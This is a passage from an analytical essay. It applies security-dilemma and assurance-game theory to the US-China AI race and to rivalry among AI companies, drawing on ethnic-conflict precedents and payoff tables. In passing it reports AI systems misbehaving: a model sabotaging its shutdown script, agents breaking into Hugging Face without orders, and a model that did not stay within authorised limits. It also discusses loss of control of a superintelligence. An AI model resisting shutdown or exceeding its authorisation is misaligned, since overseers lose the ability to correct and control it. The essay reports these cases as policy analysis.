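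Washington has the same puzzle in reverse. Chinese firms let anyone download many of their models, which might reassure Americans because their experts can examine them. Yet the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Dodge and Hochberg think China releases its models in a way that damages American companies. An American planner who distrusts China can therefore see a threat whether China hides a model or publishes it.

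AI also adds an ambiguity that missile defence did not have. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly mistake a system's failure for a hostile act. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether it was facing an accident, a reckless company or an American attack. The true explanation, that nobody had ordered the break-in, would have sounded unconvincing.

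### Whether either government has made up its mind

According to Booth and Wheeler, a government that is certain of its rival's hostility is no longer in a security dilemma. Outsiders cannot read the US and Chinese governments' intelligence estimates, but they can see whether officials disagree about the rival's intentions and whether policy allows for the rival being hostile or not.

American officials seem to disagree, since Bessent had to play down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. American policy is also mixed. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, but China could still buy the H200 under licence. Dodge and Hochberg unintentionally provide more evidence of doubt. They consider China's hostile intentions clear, and complain that the administration, in its 2026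 defence strategy, still considers "a decent peace" that China could accept possible. They have settled the dilemma of interpretation for themselves and are trying to persuade a government that is still undecided.

Beijing seems closer to a settled view, at least of the chip controls. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that many in China believe the United States talks about security but intends to contain China's development. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, accuses Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. But even if Chinese leaders are sure that the United States wants to slow China down, they may be unsure whether it would use its lead to coerce or attack them.

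The two governments still talk to each other, but this is weak evidence that they are unsure of each other's intentions, because the United States and the Soviet Union also had a hotline. Disagreement within Washington is better evidence. Both governments still appear to be in a security dilemma in Booth and Wheeler's sense, but Beijing's remaining doubt is mostly about how far Washington would go.

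### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In Kydd's terms, whether restraint is worth the risk depends not on doubt alone but on which game a government is playing and how much it trusts its rival. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, writes that the two countries face "a prisoner's dilemma in military AI", because both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. That fear fits an assurance game just as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, Washington would build autonomous weapons even if it were certain that Beijing would not.

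This may well be true of much military AI. Drone swarms are also useful against other enemies, and the only state to have them would gain a real advantage, although Capri fears that faulty AI could start a war. But armies buy such weapons year after year, so both sides may still keep to a bargain for fear that the other would match any build-up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is different. They call it a trust dilemma, which is their name for the assurance game. They do not try to show that superintelligence is coming or how powerful it would be. Instead they borrow two assumptions from Americans who want to race. The first is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival.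 Anyone who accepts these assumptions, they argue, must also accept three dangers:

- **War.** A rival that sees a decisive advantage coming has reason to attack the data centres first. If spies can steal the research, the rival can keep up, but if they cannot, it has more reason to attack.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. A decisive lead would also require very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system.
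- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country too, so an American victory might end American democracy.

All three dangers threaten a state that races alone, so Katzke and Futerman think each side would prefer mutual restraint to winning. The third may deter states less than they think, since some of the people deciding whether to race would expect to hold the power themselves.

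They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (The printed table seems to give the 2 to the state that holds back, which would contradict their argument that a state should race if its rival does.) By Kydd's threshold formula, a state with these payoffs does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too.

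In another example from the same paper, Washington thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance of China building one if Washington does not. It considers Chinese victory and loss of control equally bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Both examples are trust dilemmas, but the first requires very little trust and this one requires near certainty. Showing that the race is a trust dilemma therefore settles much less than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

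### How danger changes the game

The payoffs in this illustration are invented. Each side gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Any race, even by one side alone, has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe worth −10 to both.

If *p* is zero, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. In general, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*. This falls below 4, the value of mutual restraint, once *p* exceeds 1/15, or about 7%, and the game becomes an assurance game.

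| Outcome for the state | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| It is outraced | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Trust threshold** | None (prisoner's dilemma) | 78% | 44% |

At *p* = 0.1, a state gains 0.5 by returning restraint instead of racing alone, and loses 1.8 if it holds back while its rival races. The threshold for restraint is therefore 78% confidence that the rival will also hold back (1.8/2.3). At *p* = 0.2, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1.6, so the threshold falls to 44%.

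Two governments can therefore be playing different games because they disagree about an engineering question. Suppose Washington puts *p* at 2% and Beijing puts it at 20%. Washington would expect a payoff of 4.7 from racing alone, so it prefers that to mutual restraint. This makes it untrustworthy in Kydd's terms, though it may simply be too optimistic about the danger. If Beijing knows Washington's preference, it should race too. Evidence about the danger might change that preference, but Chinese concessions would not.

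Donald Trump's public remarks suggest a low estimate of *p*. At the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to have become more worried. His 2025 newspaper advertisement told Trump that America must win the AI war. In an essay from the month of the summit, quoted by VOA, he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If officials came to share this worry, the game could change even if their opinion of China stayed the same.

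Even if both governments put *p* above 7%, that might not be enough for cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay's argument about small errors in judging weapons also applies to small errors in judging danger. If both governments put *p* at 12%, each would prefer mutual restraint, but each might fear that the other's estimate was lower, or that the other had the same fear about its own. In this illustration, such doubts can undo cooperation until *p* reaches about 18%, where the threshold falls to one half.

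### Testing the illustration

The thresholds depend heavily on how bad the two worst outcomes are.

| Assumption | Threshold at *p* = 0.1 | Threshold at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs as above | 78% | 44% |
| Catastrophe is worth −100 | 16% | 7% |
| Being outraced is always worth −10, as bad as catastrophe | 96% | 83% |

Someone who thinks a race could end in human extinction will find the second row natural and will want restraint even with a rival they hardly trust. The third row is closer to Katzke and Futerman's assumption that governments put survival first and treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. On that assumption, a government needs a great deal of trust to show restraint, even when the danger is serious.

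Katzke and Futerman's payoffs produce a low trust threshold because they make a race almost as bad as defeat. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, the illustration can match those payoffs only if a race ends in catastrophe more than 80% of the time. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they say their argument requires only a mild preference for restraint. A mild preference is enough to make the game a trust dilemma, but not to make the required trust low.

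The illustration also assumes that a race is equally dangerous whether one state races or both do. A state racing alone might take more care. If its risk were only 5%, racing alone would be worth 4.25, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, even if a two-sided race carried a 20% risk. This is probably the best argument for racing from a safe lead, but it holds only if the rival neither catches up nor attacks. But if racing alone carried a 10% risk and a two-sided race 20%, the threshold would fall from 78% to 55%, because joining the race would add to the danger.

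Finally, the game is played only once. This fits a race whose winner might be able to prevent a second round, but it rules out the gradual bargaining that makes restraint in ordinary military AI more plausible.

### What the two governments have signalled

Chinese and American experts kept talking about AI as the rivalry worsened. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. The two governments held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons.

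At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who led the American side, said he wanted protocols for runaway agents and non-state attackers, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

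Days later the two governments announced they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) also reports his warning that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. The rule on remote access to chips followed six days later, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it.

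Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but the article mentions no agreement on military decisions.

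The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The next official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

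### Which signals cost anything

By Kydd's reasoning, raising trust from 50% to the 78% in the illustration would take a signal that a trustworthy government is about three and a half times as likely to send as an untrustworthy one. No signal in the public record is nearly that strong.

A government that hoped to race alone would still attend a dialogue, since it would lose nothing and might learn something. The promise about military decisions is also easy to make, because the two sides have not published a definition of a "major" operation or a way to check compliance, and even an aggressor would normally want its own officers in charge. According to Frudd, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. Such a command could keep humans in charge of major decisions, but Beijing cannot be sure that it will.

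The trade concessions involve more sacrifice, but not much more. Sales of H200 chips earn money, Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few, and the November rule closed another route to advanced chips. China's main concession is even easier to reverse. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and some other materials to the United States by only two months, to 27 January 2027. Beijing still prohibits sales for American military use.

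Setting up the incident channel is a weak signal, but the channel could still limit the damage from the misread moves that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. Using it could be a stronger signal. A government that reported a serious accident before its rival noticed would expose a weakness in its own systems, which a government planning to exploit the other would be reluctant to do. Sharing test results for unreleased models could be informative for a similar reason.

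Kydd expects trust to grow as states take small risks, but Xiao describes an obstacle. According to Xiao, Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency can build trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, Beijing may turn down the early steps that would give it a reason to trust Washington. Xiao proposes starting with subjects that require little trust, such as exchanging information about accidents and keeping lines of communication open in a crisis. This seems realistic, but trustworthy and untrustworthy governments would probably both agree to such steps, so agreeing would reveal little about whether a government can be trusted.

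### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg think that seeking agreed limits on AI would be a mistake. They argue that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not comply. They cite German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms agreements as precedents. They add that China would gain by slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They want the United States instead to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise while developing AI as quickly as possible.

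Their argument depends mostly on their premise about China. If Beijing would almost certainly not return restraint, Washington should not hold back at any of the thresholds above. But they infer China's intentions largely from its investments, its trade practices and its plans for Taiwan, and a frightened state might make some of the same investments. The claim about compliance is stronger, since it is easier to hide a government project in China than in the United States. But Beijing also has reason to doubt Washington's commitment, because American governments can openly abandon agreements. In 2002, after giving the required notice, the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences.

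Dodge and Hochberg also say little about the danger of winning. They report a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 runs even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. The test was contrived, and it does not show that more advanced models would escape control. But if it is evidence of danger, it should also raise their estimate of *p* for an American project.

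Their strongest argument is that verification is difficult. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. Katzke and Futerman largely agree about AI in general. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten the state they are inspecting. The problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy, as with AI.

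Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor because satellites can detect the enormous data centres it would need. But companies already build such data centres for ordinary business, and satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are doing. An agreement would therefore also need inspectors, informants or monitoring devices on the chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

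Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has a similar weakness. They report that prosecutors in Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If Washington cannot track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, it will also struggle to deny them to China. They could reply that an export ban still slows China even if some chips get through, while a poorly enforced treaty might let a cheat win. This reply is strongest if losing the race is nearly as bad as catastrophe.

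Even imperfect verification can do more than build confidence. Early detection also reduces what a cheat can expect to win, although Katzke and Futerman say that verification leaves the payoffs unchanged. Suppose inspectors had a three-in-four chance of discovering a secret race early enough for the other side to catch up. Even with no danger of catastrophe, a cheat could then expect only 2.75, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of 29%. With these payoffs, any chance of timely detection above one in three is enough to cause this change.

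The hard part is discovering a secret project early enough. A state that discovers one after three months may still be able to catch up if AI is improving gradually, but even a few weeks could be too late if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Inspections would therefore be least reliable in the kind of race that Katzke and Futerman most want to prevent.

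## Rivals inside one state: ethnic groups and AI companies

In the 1990s scholars began applying the security dilemma to ethnic groups in states that were falling apart. Rivals who share a government seem to fall outside the concept, because someone can usually order them to let inspectors in. Inspections between Washington and Beijing are hard to arrange because nobody can give either government that order. The scholars' disputes over ethnic groups are the best available guide to whether AI companies could qualify.

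### When the state falls away

In *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (1993), Barry Posen described the collapse of a multi-ethnic state as a problem of "emerging anarchy". Groups that had relied on a common police force and army suddenly have to protect themselves, and each must decide whether its neighbours are dangerous. Tang, whose later critique of this literature has the same title, calls the collapse of central authority de facto anarchy. As a practical test for it, Stuart Kaufman suggested checking whether ethnic organisations can protect people and the government no longer can.

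Posen's most original point is that a group's solidarity is a military asset. New groups rarely have many tanks or aircraft, so their strength depends on how many infantry they can raise and how hard those soldiers will fight. When a group's leaders put a patriotic history on television to strengthen their own defence, neighbouring groups see this as building an army and do the same.

Each group judges the danger from the other mostly by what the other did the last time nobody restrained it. For Serbs and Croats, that was the Second World War. By Posen's figures, the war killed about a million people in Yugoslavia, nearly half of them Serbs, and most of the Serbian dead were civilians murdered in raids. Croats lost about 200,000 people and also had reason for fear.

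Geography made things worse because many Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered pockets that Serbia could rescue only by attacking. Serbia was also much stronger at first, but it expected a rescue to become harder as Croatia found allies and built an army.

In spring 1990 Croatia redefined its Serbs as a minority and asked them for a loyalty oath. In August, Serbs in Dalmatia held a referendum on cultural autonomy behind armed roadblocks. By October, the Yugoslav army was impounding the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces. Each side could describe its own steps as precautions.

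Posen thought Russia and Ukraine were in much less danger because their shared history was less bloody, the 12 million Russians in Ukraine lived mostly in large areas near the border or the coast, and Soviet nuclear weapons remained in both countries. He warned that a Ukraine without those weapons would rely more on nationalism to motivate its army. He added that Ukraine's promise to give them up gave even nationalist Russians a reason to postpone aggression.

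Ukraine had handed over its last warheads by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. The warning looks perceptive, but the remark about postponement describes an aggressor choosing when to attack. Posen's framework identifies when conflict is likely, but it doesn't show whether the groups are frightened or predatory.

### Roe's three types

Paul Roe thought that scholars were putting very different conflicts under one label. In his 2000 article *Former Yugoslavia*, he criticised Posen and Kaufman and argued that the security dilemma explains most when scholars keep to Butterfield's version of it. In *Ethnic Violence and the Societal Security Dilemma* (2004), he divided security dilemmas into three types. The invented neighbours Arvenia and Belmark can illustrate them.

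| Type | What drives the rivalry | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight** | Both want only security and could both have it, but they misread each other | Each wants to be left alone and thinks the other wants the passes |
| **Regular** | Both want only security, but they cannot both have it | Each feels safe only with the larger army |
| **Loose** | Malign aims | Belmark has wanted the passes from the start |

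Only the tight type clearly fits Butterfield's tragedy. Roe himself had used a narrower test in *Misperception and ethnic conflict* (2002), Boulding's illusory incompatibility, which would exclude the regular type.

In that article, Roe also moved the concept away from armies, arguing that a group can fear for its identity (its language, schools and customs) as a state fears for its territory. He called the result a societal security dilemma. His case study is Tirgu Mures, a Transylvanian city where Romanians and Hungarians fought for three days in March 1990, leaving about six people dead and more than 250 injured.

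Nicolae Ceausescu's regime in Romania had severely restricted teaching in Hungarian, and after his overthrow the Hungarian minority wanted its schools and university back. Some Romanian pupils had to leave their school buildings to make room, and their families and teachers protested. In Roe's account, many Romanians wrongly took the Hungarian demands as a threat to their own identity. The Romanian state was too weak to give the two sides a clear way to explain what they wanted.

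Unlike Yugoslavia, Romania did not break up. Its government still functioned, and a thin line of police stood between the crowds on the second day. Tirgu Mures is a closer precedent for AI companies than Croatia is, because the rivals there had a government above them and were not competing in arms. For the same reasons, it is hard to see how Tirgu Mures would meet Tang's conditions.

### Tang's objection and Bilgic's reply

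Tang complains that writers on ethnic conflict defined the security dilemma so broadly that almost any escalating quarrel would fit. Bilgic (2012) summarises the objection in *Towards a new societal security dilemma*, saying that Posen, Kaufman and Roe each left out at least one of Tang's three essential conditions. The objection is strong on intentions, because Roe's "loose" type of security dilemma allows for malign aims.

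Tang's version is also hard to apply to Yugoslavia. Roe thinks Croatia's government was seeking security when it removed Serbs from public posts, while Tang thinks it was threatening them "not only symbolically but physically". Tang calls Croatia's president, Franjo Tudjman, an aggressor, even if the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic made him one.

Bilgic concludes from such disagreements that analysts should stop sorting intentions into benign and malign, and ask instead what each leader thought security required and which means he chose. This would make for better history, but it would be less help to outside governments. A government deciding whether to offer Croatia guarantees or threaten it with sanctions would still need to know whether Tudjman would stop once he felt safe. The distinction between benign and malign intentions can also be useful in other cases even if it is hard to apply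 to this one.

Bilgic's other criticism is more persuasive. Scholars often treat anarchy as something that happens to leaders, when leaders may have produced it. Kaufman, for instance, blamed Milosevic's deliberate policies for the collapse that then made everyone afraid.

The concept may still apply inside states. *Tracing the security dilemma in civil wars*, a thesis on Angola and Mozambique after the Portuguese empire fell, finds that mutual insecurity played an important part in both wars. Anarchy is easy to show in these cases because the Portuguese had left. Tang would still ask whether one of the movements had meant to take power by force regardless of what the others did.

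Mitchell stretches the concept furthest. His cycle of insecurity requires only escalation, an uncertain environment and collective identities that depend on each other. He applies it to Northern Ireland, where the British state never collapsed. Kaufman's test would fit parts of Belfast in August 1969, when mobs burned Catholic homes and the police failed to stop them, but it would hardly fit the whole province for the next thirty years. Mitchell's looser conditions can cover the entire conflict. They would also cover much of business rivalry, so we cannot use them to settle whether AI companies belong.

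### A government that has chosen not to govern

AI companies in the same country do not operate under anarchy in any ordinary sense. If one stole another's model, the victim could sue and the police could arrest the thief. The companies fail both parts of Kaufman's test, because the state can protect them from attack and none has an army to protect itself.

If two AI companies promised each other to slow down, probably nobody would enforce the promise. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But no American law limits how quickly those developers may build more capable models. Competition law may even forbid rivals from agreeing to a delay.

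The American government can restrain AI companies but has mostly chosen not to, whereas Yugoslavia's government had lost the ability to restrain its ethnic groups, so it would be misleading to call the companies' situation de facto anarchy. Bilgic's point about leaders who make their own anarchy still applies. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, which the governor then vetoed. Companies that lobby against rules have a weaker excuse when they say that nobody will restrain their rivals.

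The answer is different for companies in different countries. No court could make both Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek keep a bargain, so the anarchy between their governments affects them too.

### What a company has to lose

A company that falls behind may lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over how AI develops, and may even go bankrupt. But its employees are not physically harmed, and some of them find jobs with the winner. Serbs and Croats armed because they feared attack, a much greater danger than these companies face.

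Commercial rivalry falls outside Tang's definition of a security dilemma. Companies don't threaten each other's security, in the ordinary sense, by competing. If "security" included market share, they would be threatening it on purpose, because the point of competing is to take a rival's customers. Tang would then have to classify the market as a deadlock.

AI companies come closer to a security dilemma in another way, because some of their founders worried that a careless rival would be the first to build a dangerous system. Worry about Google's lead was one reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Each new company gave the others one more competitor to worry about, so people who wanted only to make AI safer may have sped up the race they feared, a pattern like the one Butterfield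 described. The case still lacks anarchy, because a government could have set a standard of care for all of them.

### Why the problem looks like collective action

A collective-action problem arises when everyone in a group would be better off if all made some sacrifice, but each does better by leaving the sacrifice to the others. Suppose five companies must each decide whether to delay a new model for safety tests. Skipping the delay raises a company's own payoff by 3, but the added danger lowers every company's payoff by 1, including its own.

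| One company's payoff | The other four delay | The other four skip |
|---|---|---|
| **It delays** | 0 | −4 |
| **It skips** | 2 | −2 |

Each player does better by 2 by skipping, whatever the others do, so all five skip and each ends up with −2. If all had delayed, each would have had 0. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance cannot help.

Most of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people outside the industry. Suppose each skipped delay lowers every company's payoff by only 0.5 and the public's by 10. If all five companies skip, each now earns 0.5, more than the 0 it would get if all delayed. The companies are no longer trapped, and even perfect trust among them would not protect the public. The security dilemma literature has no equivalent, because the people who suffer from the rivalries it describes are mainly the rivals.

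### Where the other two tests still apply

Booth and Wheeler's phrase "states and other actors" would include companies, but only on matters affecting security. A dispute over chatbot prices does not qualify. If an AI product might help someone attack a power grid, a chief executive who must decide whether a rival's safety pause is sincere has at least a similar problem. The rival may really be worried, or it may be having technical trouble and want the others to wait.

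Kydd's model applies even more widely, because it requires only payoffs and beliefs. If some executives would rather slow down than win, provided the others slowed down too, they are in an assurance game and need enough trust in the others to do so.

Going first requires a lot of trust when there are several companies. Under the invented payoffs used earlier for Arvenia, cooperating with one rival is worthwhile only if that rival is at least 67% likely to cooperate. Suppose a company has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the bargain, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping it. The chance that all four keep it is about 66%, just below the threshold, so the company could think well of every competitor and still reasonably refuse to go first.

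So it is useful to ask whether the companies' conduct in 2026 suggests that they are in an assurance game with too little trust, or that they simply want to win.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that prefers restraint but doubts its rivals would behave this way, but so would a company that wants to win, since a pause sets it back least when it is far ahead. By Kydd's reasoning, a promise that binds only when it is easy to keep gives rivals very little information. Even if mistrust was the motive, rivals now had less reason to expect Anthropic to stop when doing so would put it at a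 disadvantage.

A letter that AI employees wrote in July is weak evidence about the companies either way, because its signers do not decide when to train or sell a model. Staff can still discourage racing, since a company that alarms its researchers may lose them. An NDTV report in September described one, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the equity made his warning more credible than signing a letter would have.

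On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself only to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment.

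This is the best evidence of an assurance game. Anthropic did alone what it could do without falling behind, and asked others to join it on the part that would make it lose the race. Evaluators may also expose embarrassing weaknesses, which gives the pledge some value as a signal. How much depends on what they are allowed to see and whether they are allowed to publish it.

Support for the proposal may also reflect self-interest, since freezing the race benefits whoever is ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for the lead on Artificial Analysis's September index of model performance. But the executives' positions do not simply follow the rankings. Elon Musk, whose xAI was behind, also endorsed the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg, whose Meta also trailed, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over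 Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The release does not show whether Anthropic was willing to stop, because a company waiting for its rivals to stop first would also have kept releasing models.

OpenAI gave up something more tangible when it abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That was real restraint, and it did not depend on what anyone else did. But a company also has selfish reasons not to sell a product that might break into its customers' computers, so the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model it considered sound.

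On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that wanted only to win could sign without changing its plans, so signing does not show which companies want restraint. The accord also does not address the pace of development, where mistrust matters most.

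OpenAI had asked for more earlier that month, when it called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). A company would have reason to want a rule that binds everyone if it were in an assurance game or in the situation shown in the table above. A large company might also want one because it expects the paperwork to hurt smaller competitors. The request would be more convincing if the rule burdened OpenAI more than its rivals.

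On this evidence, some executives probably do prefer a joint slowdown, but none has yet given up much to show it, and at least one major company doubts that a slowdown is needed. Unlike two states that fear each other, the companies can take the problem to their government.

### What a government could do

A government can change the payoffs for every company at once. In the five-company example, a fine of 3 for skipping the tests would make delaying the better choice whatever the others did. All five would end up with 0 instead of −2, so they might welcome the fine. In the version where the public bears most of the harm, they would resist it, so the government would have to impose it over their objections. No authority can impose such a fine on the United States and China, whether or not they would welcome it.

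A government can also inspect the companies in its territory. Its inspectors, unlike a rival state's, are not enemies and can go to prison for leaking secrets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, whether or not the owner agrees. Evaluators placed inside AI companies with similar legal authority would not depend on each company's continued goodwill. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law and make developers pay for the damage their systems do, which would lead them to take some of the public's losses into account.

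Such powers stop at the border, so a rule made in Washington would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek. An American president who thinks China will win if American companies slow down has much the same reason for inaction as a company that fears its competitors. Trump promised never to "stifle" AI on the day of the accord, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Fear of China is a serious argument against forcing a long pause on American companies alone, but a poor one against compulsory evaluators or accident reports, which would slow them very little.
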